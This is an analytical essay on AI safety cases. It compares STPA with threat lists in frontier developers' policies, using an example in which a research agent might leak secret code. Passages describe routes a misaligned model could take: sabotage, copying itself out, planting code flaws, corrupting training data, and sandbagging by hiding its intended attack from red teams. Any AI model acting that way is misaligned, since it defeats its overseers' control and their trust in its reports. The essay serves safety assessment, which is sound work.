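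Mylius took his scenario from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. In it, an AI company uses a language-model agent to help its researchers run experiments. The agent can read and change code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The safety case has to show that the agent will not send the company's secret code to anyone outside. Mylius limited his analysis to the period when the agent is in use and assumed that the company had already built and tested its safeguards.

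Mylius listed six losses, all of them to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. Without losses to others on the list, an analyst could carry out every later step correctly and never ask whether the agent could hurt a member of the public.

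Mylius listed 18 hazards, printed four and analysed one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to spot in a long list. They also warn against naming a component in a hazard, and all four that Mylius prints are things the agent does. This suits his scope, but the loss he studies is any unauthorized loss of intellectual property, and an engineer could cause that without the agent by accidentally uploading the code. A hazard worded for the whole system, such as "secret code leaves the company's control", would cover that mistake.

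The control diagram includes the researchers who use the agent, models that monitor it, a human auditor, software that passes work between them, and a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards. Mylius listed the unsafe control actions for four commands and traced one from each to a loss scenario. The four concern resets of the agent's memory, audits of its work, its access to files, and a shutdown that comes too late. He chose them to show a range of causes and does not claim they are the most important.

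### A shutdown that comes too late

The blue team can shut down the deployment. Mylius applied the four types to that command.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The team does not give the command | The team leaves the deployment running when the agent sends data out |
| The team gives it and causes a hazard | The team shuts the deployment down when the agent has sent nothing out |
| The team gives it at the wrong time | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send data out |
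| The team continues it for the wrong time | The team keeps the deployment shut long after it has investigated and dealt with the incident |

Two of these errors put the code at risk, and the other two make the company lose research time. Mylius links the delayed shutdown to 12 of his 18 hazards.

In his loss scenario, the team detects an attempt to send data out. The company is under competitive pressure to finish important research, so the team lets the agent continue and monitors it more closely. The attempt succeeds, and the company loses its code. It has also set a precedent that business priorities can override the shutdown procedure.

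Mylius gives four causes and advises turning causes like these into safety requirements, but he does not write out the requirements for this scenario. The second and third columns of the table show what they might look like.

| Cause | Possible requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security procedures | No research deadline justifies a delay | Records of how the company treated deadlines after past alerts |
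| The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring makes it safe to finish the task | The team must shut down first and investigate afterwards | Unannounced drills that measure the time from alert to shutdown |
| Security staff lack the authority to stop work when research leaders resist | A named security officer can stop the deployment without anyone's consent | A drill in which research leaders object and the officer goes ahead |
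| Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay | The company agrees on the conditions for a shutdown before any incident | A dated decision that the board has signed |

In this scenario, the monitor's alert is correct, the team understands it, and the shutdown command would work if anyone gave it. The monitor would do very well in tests, and a safety case that relied on those tests would miss the danger. This scenario is the best argument for STPA in Mylius's paper, because an analyst who lists the ways a monitor can fail has no reason to ask whether the people who read its alerts are free to act on them.

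The four types led Mylius to ask about a late shutdown, but he relied on his knowledge of how companies behave to explain why one might happen. Research leaders are central to the scenario, but he left them out of his list of the people and programs in the system. If an analyst included them as controllers with the power to overrule a shutdown, the four types would apply to that power too. Mylius suggests that a broader analysis could include senior leadership, regulators and the companies that supply computing power.

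The scenario above, in which the team has correct information and still acts unsafely, covers only one of Thomas's four classes. The same delay could also happen because the alert reaches the team hours late, because the team orders a shutdown at once but has to wait for the only engineer with permission to carry it out, or because the order arrives on time but the running jobs take hours to stop. None of the four requirements in the table would help with any of these.

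If an alert shut the deployment down automatically, a person's possible reasons for hesitating would no longer matter, including reasons that nobody has listed. But the automatic shutdown would be a new controller in the diagram, with four ways of going wrong. For example, it might stop the research so often without cause that the company switches it off.

### From the analysis to a safety case

In an appendix, Mylius shows how to turn an STPA into a safety case. He uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, and each output of the analysis becomes a level of claims. The table follows the delayed shutdown from the top of the tree to the bottom. The last column lists what would have to be true for the claims below to be enough.

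| Level | Claim in the example | Completeness claim for the level below |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent is safe to use inside the company | The list contains every unacceptable loss |
| Loss | The company does not lose intellectual property without authorization | The hazards cover every way the loss could happen |
| Hazard | The agent does not send sensitive data to outsiders | The control actions on the list are enough to prevent the hazard |
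| Control action | The blue team's power to shut down the deployment does its part in preventing this | The unsafe control actions cover every way this could go wrong |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not delay a shutdown after an attempt | The loss scenarios cover every cause of a delay |
| Loss scenario | Research pressure does not make the team delay | The requirements deal with every cause in the scenario |
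| Evidence | The results of drills and the officer's written authority | None |

Mylius writes that a developer who follows this pattern can build confidence that the case "has not missed any causal factors". The four types help with only one of the table's six completeness claims, the one about unsafe control actions. They guarantee only that no type is missing, and the analyst still has to identify the contexts. If any of the other five claims is false, the safety case can fail even if every claim below it is true.

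Mylius describes the step from the system to its losses as an "enumeration or decomposition" argument, and allows the same choice for the step from a loss to its hazards. He therefore leaves open whether these splits are exhaustive by logic or simply lists of what someone thought of. A developer could strengthen the first step of his pattern by using an outcome split that is exhaustive by definition, but that would not help with the steps below it.

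The pattern also helps a developer see what to revise when something changes, whether or not the analysis is complete, because every claim is linked to the loss it concerns. Suppose the company reorganizes and the security officer now reports to the head of research. The evidence about the officer's authority no longer holds. The developer can trace this up through the loss scenario and the delayed shutdown to the hazard, and see that the claim about intellectual property needs attention. In a safety case written as ordinary prose, the outdated claim might go unnoticed.

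### What the safety case inherits

Mylius assumes that the hazards come from a threat model someone has already developed. His analysis therefore still needs a list of threats, and it examines one of them in great detail. If the threat model left something out, the hazards will probably leave it out too, and no later step involves searching for it directly.

Mylius suggests that the loss scenarios may also lead a company to update its threat models or recognize a new area of risk. Leveson and Thomas describe a more specific check. Every unsafe control action must link to a hazard, so an analyst who finds a clearly harmful command that links to no hazard has found a gap in the list of hazards. Suppose an analyst working only on leaks notices that an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt a safety test on another model. No hazard on the list covers this, so the analyst adds one. But the check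 works only for harms that involve a command in the diagram, and only if the analyst recognizes the command as harmful.

Analysts ask the four questions only about the controllers and commands in the diagram, so the analysis misses any that the diagram leaves out. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. A company might keep its main servers and its backup monitoring in the same room, but the diagram would still show them as separate boxes. Mylius says that the diagram for a real deployment would have to include further protections, such as software that blocks data leaks. He also leaves out the company's work before deployment, so if the blue team misjudged a safeguard during that work, no step in his analysis would examine the mistake as a command someone gave.

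Even if the diagram is right, the list of loss scenarios can still be incomplete. The delayed shutdown scenario has four causes. A fifth could be that the company lost a week of work to a false alert the previous month, so the person on duty wants to be certain this time. The four requirements in the table do not mention false alarms, though the drills might reveal the problem if participants did not know they were drills.

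The strongest completeness claim that STPA supports is conditional. If the hazards are complete and the diagram contains every relevant controller and command, then no type of unsafe control action is missing for those commands. A developer can defend that claim, but to defend the top claim of a safety case, it must also support both conditions. STPA offers ways to improve the hazard list and the diagram, but it doesn't show that either is complete.

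### Cost, judgement and checking

The table of unsafe control actions grows quickly. The commands in Mylius's analysis are numbered up to at least 24. With 24 commands, the four types of unsafe control action produce 96 questions, and Thomas's four classes turn these into 384 broad scenarios before anyone has written down a specific cause. Mylius accepts that critics may find STPA slow and expensive. He replies that companies can reuse much of an analysis for other products and threats, that flaws cost more to fix after release, and that a team can begin with one loss and add others later. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. He also expects language models to do some of the work, since the method breaks it into small, well-defined tasks, though he notes that other researchers consider this experimental.

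When threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, Mylius recommends preventing those "rather than attempting to achieve full coverage". This reduces the work, which is sensible for a company with limited staff, but it weakens the case for completeness. The company would skip the questions most likely to reveal threats it had not already identified, and finding those threats was the reason for using a systematic method.

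Critics may also object that STPA is subjective, because it produces descriptions and no probabilities. Mylius answers that there is little data on the worst AI risks and that numerical methods can break down for events with no precedent. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers for rare events, but it does not make a judgement without numbers any more accurate. A developer who has to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1% also gets no figure from STPA, either for the scenarios it found or for any it missed.

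Analysts can also disagree about what belongs in the diagram or which contexts matter. Thomas lists "less dependence on who is doing the analysis" among the advantages of his new approach, which suggests the older one depended a good deal on the analyst.

Mylius's most modest proposal is to use STPA as a check on safety cases that developers have already written. A reviewer can go through the commands in the diagram and check whether the safety case has a claim that deals with each unsafe control action. Any missing claim is a possible defeater that the reviewer can name. If no claims are missing, the case covers the diagram, which is worth knowing but is less than covering every threat. The check is therefore much better at showing that a safety case is incomplete than at showing that it is complete.

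Mylius tried something close to this with the sketch by Korbak and colleagues, and found several factors that a developer could address to strengthen the case. It was an easy test, because Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive. A harder test, which Mylius recommends, would use a real system and information from the people who built it. He proposes that a company assign one or two people to a single threat model, compare their loss scenarios with the risks that its current methods had found, and record the cost. For the research agent, the reviewers could start with the shutdown. If the company's only evidence were the monitor's detection rate, they could not tell how long the team might wait after an alert.

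## The argument for listing threats one by one

Mylius analysed a threat that somebody had already chosen, and frontier developers also begin with chosen threats. A developer lists a few threats that could end in catastrophe, decides how capable a model must be before each one becomes realistic, and prepares protections for that point. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 companies had published safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has to strengthen its protections.

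### From a threat to a safeguard

Meta's policy is a simple example of the steps. Meta first names an outcome, such as the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It then describes scenarios that could lead to that outcome, such as a small group of these people learning enough to complete complex laboratory work. Finally, it asks how much a model would help. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it promises to stop development. The outcomes at the top of Meta's list look like an outcome tree, but Meta ties each one to a particular kind of attack, so the list does not cover other kinds of harm.

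OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic risk assessment process" in which staff draw on internal research and, where they think it appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI has used this process to identify four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It divides all of them except manipulation into three tiers. In the lowest cyber tier, a model might give attackers about as much help as public sources do. In the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Before deployment, testers run evaluations that stand in for the real threat. OpenAI promises that if the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model until it has added protections.

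Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four entries.

| Threat | When it becomes serious | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on what the model will discuss, access controls, red-teaming, and security against theft |
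| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the few specialists whose expertise such a weapon now requires | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Public reports on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring of it |
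| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI probably doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and better red-teaming |

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it goes through the threats in turn, estimates the risk that remains after its protections, and gives an overall judgement. The February *Risk Report* (2026) begins with sabotage by Anthropic's own models. The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, including holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company, and distorting decisions inside a government.

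The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires every signatory to assess a list of four risk categories, the same four as in OpenAI's framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks from their model, starting from broad kinds of harm, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers. METR quotes the requirement that these include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model", which means a company always has a level of danger to watch for.

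The fixed list stops a signatory from quietly dropping an inconvenient category. The signatory must also search for threats that are not on the list, but a regulator can more easily check that it searched than that it found everything. Even a threat that signatories must consider may get little testing. OpenAI, for example, has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release.

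### What developers claim about their lists

None of these developers claims to have listed every threat. OpenAI limits its framework to "foreseeable and material" risks and says its definition "currently addresses" the four categories. Anthropic says its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wants to stay focused on its highest-priority catastrophic risks. It also promises to explain in each Risk Report how it decided which threats to assess. In the policies METR quotes, Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, the coding company Magic counts "at least four threat models", and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, offers an "initial list".

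This wording is honest, but a developer that uses such a list in a safety case must also claim that the remainder is small enough to ignore.

Anthropic came close to making that claim explicit in August. It divided the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into parts:

expected harm = harm by the eight listed routes + harm by other routes + harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered.

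The first two terms cover misalignment that arises naturally, and the middle one is the remainder. Anthropic then argues that the middle term is low, essentially because its staff thought carefully about how misalignment might cause a catastrophe and these were the routes they found. This is some evidence, since searching hard and finding nothing new justifies more confidence than never searching. But it can't yield a number, and readers can't judge how hard the staff searched.

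### Threats that testers can act out

The best reason to use a list is that testers can turn each entry into an experiment. Clymer and colleagues start with an unacceptable outcome, identify a strategy that could lead to it, and then choose a "proxy task", a safe exercise that is meant to be easier than the strategy or necessary for it. In one of their examples, the outcome is that AI systems gain destructive power on their own, and the strategy is to earn money and make copies of themselves on the internet until they have large financial resources. The proxy task is to use a browser, without human help, to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. If a system fails even after its developers have trained it on examples of the task, it probably could not carry out the strategy.

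The claim that a model will not help to cause a blackout is too broad to test directly. A tester has to choose a way of causing a blackout and see whether the model can do it. Any developer that wants experimental evidence therefore has to list threats at some point, even if its safety case starts with an outcome tree.

Tests also let a developer follow a threat from one model to the next. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi compares scores on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Such scores give the company a warning that a general claim about safety would not.

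A test gives warning of a threat only while it is hard enough for the models taking it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the report's implications for cybersecurity (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but the post describes it as less sure of that than before. The threat is still on the list, and the developer must now find other evidence about it.

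A list also makes it easier to use experts. A specialist in pathogens can judge the biological entry without knowing how hackers work. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so it plans to consult national security officials about that entry. Anthropic lets outside reviewers take different sections of a Risk Report according to their expertise.

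Some threats can also need their own analysis when a broader argument is not enough. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Both points would apply to many routes to sabotage, including some that nobody had listed. Anthropic found them reassuring but not "sufficient on their own", so it also examined the most salient routes individually. The list complements the general points by giving reviewers something specific to check.

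### Correcting one entry at a time

When a developer learns that it has described a threat badly, it can rewrite that entry without changing the others. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of such changes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for automated research into two levels. In April 2026 it reworded the research threshold after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either doubling the growth in AI's abilities or doubling the output of researchers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

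Outsiders can find mistakes in an entry too. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey mistake may have mattered little, but the overlooked possibility was a gap in the threat model, and METR could point to it because Anthropic had written the threat down.

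Clymer and colleagues would make this kind of criticism routine. They want independent experts to write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case. They argue that a developer can leave out a threat and that an evaluator who reads only the safety case may not notice. Leveson and others have distrusted safety cases for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for capable red teams so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

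Outside review of this kind is still limited. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports because they make the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

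A company that can correct its list one entry at a time can also remove entries that way. METR's comparison shows cyber operations on Anthropic's list in 2025. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the February 2026 rewrite removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons. He guesses that the company may have dropped the cyber entry because its models would now pass every test. Less than six months later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The method did not ensure that evidence about computer break-ins would still reach the Risk Report, and it did so only because it also bore on misalignment, which Anthropic had kept on its list.

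### A few tripwires

Some defenders of lists would accept all the gaps. They think a developer should concentrate on a few threats that are both severe and plausible, and use them as tripwires. A tripwire is an ability that obliges the developer to act once a model has it or might have it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* takes its title from the form of these rules, in which a developer commits to a certain action if a model has a certain ability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explains that one hope behind such policies was to get developers to tie dangerous abilities to threat models and so build agreement about the risks. That aim doesn't depend on covering every threat, and a few clear examples might serve it better than a long list that people don't read.

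Suppose a developer knows of ten threats, and three of them account for 90% of the total risk. Halving the risk from those three would remove 45% of the total, while eliminating the other seven would remove only 10%. A developer with limited staff should start with the three, even if it must ignore the other seven for a while.

The order of the list should depend on the severity of each threat as well as its probability. Clymer and colleagues borrow a table from aviation that ranks hazards on five levels of severity and five of likelihood. An event of a given likelihood may be tolerable if it would do little damage but unacceptable if it could destroy an aircraft. For AI, they suggest that severity might range from an accident that kills 10 to 100 people to the complete loss of human control over the future, and that regulators should accept a far lower probability for the latter.

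Some threats also deserve attention because they can lead to others. Anthropic watches automated AI research partly because it could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list "(and more)" would develop very quickly. If that is right, a developer that detects automated AI research gets an early warning about threats it has not listed.

The strongest argument for tripwires extends that idea. The developer claims that any unlisted catastrophe would require a model so capable that it would already have crossed one of the listed thresholds. This is a different kind of completeness claim, because the list can miss some threats as long as a model would cross a listed threshold before it could carry them out.

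Whether this is true depends on how evenly models improve across areas. If general ability drives most dangerous abilities, a model that could invent a new way to cause a catastrophe would probably also do well on the tests for biology, hacking or research. But a model can be strong in one area and weak in others. And some harms, such as giving wrong drug doses on a large scale, need none of the abilities these tests measure.

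Another difficulty is that once a model has crossed the first tripwire, the developer needs either a new list or a response that also works against unlisted threats, such as keeping the model away from important systems. Anthropic, for example, now plans to keep its protections against known biological weapons in place permanently, but the filters among them that look for dangerous biology would do little to stop an agent from sabotaging research.

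A tripwire also works only if the developer has fixed the response in advance. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic replaced most of its fixed safety levels with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because it did not think it could specify in advance which tests and protections each threshold would need. thezvi objects that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if the matter is important enough to it. GovAI is more sympathetic and thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. Both may be right, because the change probably made the policy more honest but also made it easier to cross a threshold without responding.

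Tripwires are therefore a good way to decide what to work on first, but they do not by themselves show that the total risk is acceptable. In the example with ten threats, a developer that halved the risk from the three worst would still have 55% of the original risk, plus any risk from threats it had never identified.

### The premise about the red team

Anyone who uses a list to argue that a model is safe relies on the people who wrote it. Clymer and colleagues state this openly in their inability argument, which has six premises:

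- A red team has identified strategies that users or AI systems could use to cause the unacceptable outcomes.
- Its proxy tasks are such that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
- The AI systems fail the tasks even after training on them.
- The training reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have.
- The systems will still be unable to do the tasks later in the deployment, even if they learn or someone modifies them.
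- The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI systems at finding strategies.

Testers can investigate the third premise by running experiments on the model. The last premise, the completeness claim, is instead about how well one group of people searches for threats compared with everyone else who might search, including the model.

Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will "inevitably miss threat vectors", so the argument can't depend on the red team finding everything. It needs a weaker premise. The developer must be able to say that the strategies attackers will find but the red team missed would fail too. Control arguments need the same premise, because their red teams also try to list the ways users or models might get around the safeguards.

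One way to support it is to compare the red team with its opponents. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer work out who the malicious actors might be, what resources they have, and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe. If the product is popular, the attackers may put in more hours than the red team. Thirty red-teamers working 40 hours a week for ten weeks put in 12,000 hours. If a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends two hours trying to misuse it, the attackers put in 20,000 hours. Experts should achieve more per hour than casual users, but the users will have more varied ideas and can continue after the red team has finished.

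The red team may also neglect methods that ordinary users know. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

A wide margin of safety also supports the argument, because it helps with unlisted threats in a way that another entry on the list would not. A developer can measure the margin by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task and seeing how far short it falls. Suppose the easiest listed route to a catastrophe needs work that would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the model reliably manages only two-hour tasks. For the model to complete a route that the red team missed, that route would have to be about 50 times easier than any the team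 found. That is possible, but much less worrying than a missed route of about the same difficulty as the listed ones.

The margin has to allow for "scaffolding", the software and prompting methods used to get more out of a model. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any task. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers either leave enough room for scaffolding to improve or watch for improvements and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal is possible only if the weights are still secure. OpenAI similarly treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world.

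One of Anthropic's goals would make part of the premise measurable. By the time it reaches the threshold for automated research, the company wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. If outsiders reported 50 jailbreaks in six months and the internal team had already found 45 of them, that would be better evidence of how competitive the team is than a statement that it is highly skilled. The overlap could also help to estimate how many jailbreaks both groups had missed.

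The goal covers only part of the problem. A jailbreak gets past a safeguard that the developer has already decided to build, so someone who beats every bounty hunter at finding jailbreaks may still fail to think of a harm for which no safeguard exists. The most dangerous attackers also probably don't report what they find for payment.

### When the model finds the route

The premise also requires the red team to keep up with the AI systems, which may devise strategies of their own. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer can address this by testing how well the systems plan. In 2024 that was often a good answer, because a model that loses track of a plan after a few steps will not devise a clever route to catastrophe that the red team missed.

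But the answer stops working as models get better, at about the time when it matters most. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber tier if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A red team that tested such a model against its own list of attacks would learn how well the model performs those attacks, but much less about the attacks the model might invent.

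A model can find a route that the red team missed without being cleverer than the team. It can try thousands of things, and it may lack the assumptions that make people overlook an option. For example, an engineer testing whether an agent can break into another company's network may design the test around attackers who want data. An agent that is only trying to finish its task could break in because the network happens to contain a file it needs. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

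Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as potentially strong evidence but weak on scalability, meaning how well they will work for much more capable systems. They expect that a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of these abilities. There would then be no margin of safety, which is the best reason for thinking that unlisted strategies would fail. A developer may then turn to control or trustworthiness arguments, but a control argument has the same problem, because its red team must list the ways a capable model might escape the controls.

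### Putting models on the red team

Developers can reply that red teams can use models to look for attacks. A model that can invent a new attack after release should also be able to invent it when the red team asks. The developer could run many copies for weeks before release, give them the best tools available, and add whatever they found to the list. The search would then improve as models do, so the red team would no longer fall behind simply because its members are human.

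The reply is strongest for misuse, where the developer might even have a better model than the attackers. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which Axios describes as apparently more powerful than the best of its Mythos models. A company in that position could use the stronger model to look for ways of misusing the weaker one before customers get access. Its red team would then have a more capable assistant than a thief or a terrorist who had only the released model. This advantage would disappear if attackers could get an equally good model elsewhere, and it would not help with the risks of using the stronger model inside the company.

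Even then, the developer has to put enough effort into the search. A few thousand runs before release might not reveal what millions of users will find over a year, and new scaffolding could appear after the red team has finished. People must also decide which of the model's suggestions are realistic. A model could produce 10,000 possible attacks in a day, but experts could build proper tests for only a few of them.

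For misalignment, the reply is weaker because the model being examined might not cooperate. Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might "sandbag", or pretend to be less capable than they are. A model that intended to sabotage its developer could suggest many plausible routes and leave out the one it meant to use. Similarly, Anthropic says that when AI does much of the work of assessing risk, analysts must consider that "much of the key evidence is suspect", because AI systems may have manipulated it.

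A developer could ask a different model to search, perhaps one from another company with different training. It could also hide a known weakness in a test system and see whether the model reports it. Either check would help show whether the red team's models are searching as well as they can. But a model might report a planted flaw because it recognizes a test, and two models trained on much the same text may overlook the same route.

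## The objection that neither method can show completeness

Adding a second model to the red team makes a list of threats longer but doesn't show that the list is complete. Some critics think outcome trees and STPA have the same problem, but their complaints differ. Some say the writers of a safety case search with a bias, because they hope to find that the system is safe. Others say the writers search without a proper method. A few say no search could be enough for frontier AI, however fair and methodical. Each complaint calls for a different remedy. For example, a company can reduce bias by paying hostile reviewers, but those reviewers can't report a threat they haven't imagined either.

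### Looking for safety and finding it

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term narrowly, for an argument that a system is safe. In slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people interpret evidence in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. Engineers who set out to prove a system safe will therefore gather evidence that it is safe and build an argument from it. They can always find some, even for a dangerous system, so a regulator learns little from seeing it. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems based on such arguments.

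This objection applies even to a safety case that starts from her own method. In Mylius's example, somebody has to support the claim that research pressure does not make the team delay a shutdown, and a manager given that job will probably remember the drills that went well.

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

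Critics often cite the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. He found that BAE Systems, which had done most of the work on the aircraft's safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

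The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was therefore on the list, but nobody had finished assessing it. Nimrod is strong evidence that people who expect a system to be safe will assess it badly, but weak evidence that lists leave threats out. A frontier developer could make the same mistake even with a very long list. If its staff thought a new model was safe because the previous five had done no harm, they might list sabotage as a threat and never finish testing for it.

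Leveson's slides state that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's own conclusion was narrower. He thought a careful safety case would have caught the danger, and he wanted the writers of safety cases to concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem, a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

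Peter Wilkinson accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that bias is a problem. He helped regulate North Sea oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster and later helped set up Australia's offshore regulator, so he is defending systems he worked on. He answers that British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case rigorously, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. He adds that fixed rules have the same weakness, because a company that follows every rule may still be unsafe. He also disputes her claim, made without a source, that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

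Other engineers disagree about how serious the bias is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible worry. A contributor to a mailing list on system safety reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors, and noted that some companies present the same case for the same equipment whether or not the regulator calls it a safety case. Someone in the same discussion suggested a different danger, that people accept a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it.

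Wilkinson's reply depends on a strong regulator. For frontier AI, the risk case that Clymer and colleagues propose would supply some of the challenge that is missing without one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair warning about claiming a precedent for risk cases, but it doesn't show that a second team with the opposite goal would miss what the first team overlooked.

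### Searching without a method

Leveson does not think hostile review is enough. In a mailing-list post, Leveson (2014) described a new standard for air traffic control that agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written together. A great many people had checked it. She called the analysis behind it "dangerously incomplete", and her team easily found important missing cases. The agencies and experts had used fault trees and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial event, and had assumed that only component failures cause accidents. In her view, they had also made up their probabilities, particularly those for human behaviour.

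Leveson was describing her own project and does not identify the missing cases, so readers can't check how serious they were. But her account is a reason not to judge a list by the number of experts who approved it. If the experts all assume that accidents begin with a broken part, they can all miss the same accident. Until engineers have better ways to tell whether a design meets its safety goals, she would rather have regulators require particular tasks, including hazard analysis, as an American military standard does.

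Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make a similar complaint about AI. They divide risk modelling into two linked tasks. Scenario building means setting out each step from a source of risk to the harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely and severe each scenario is. They say safety cases can replace neither task, because safety cases are not meant to build a comprehensive set of scenarios or to estimate risk. They also find that published AI scenarios usually concentrate on one field, such as cyberattacks, and do not cover the whole chain of steps.

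For example, suppose a model solves few hacking exercises, and the developer argues persuasively that it therefore poses little cyber risk. The score measures what the model can do, but not who would use it, which targets they would choose, or what would happen after a break-in. A weak hacker might still bring down a hospital that runs old software and has no backups. If nobody traced the steps from the model's use to that kind of harm, a well-written argument about the score could hide the omission from readers.

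Touzet and colleagues want to keep safety cases, but they want developers to model the risks first and then use the results in the safety case, which is close to what Mylius does with STPA. Two of them, Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie, also co-wrote the paper on confidence that applied the Assurance 2.0 method to a cyber safety case.

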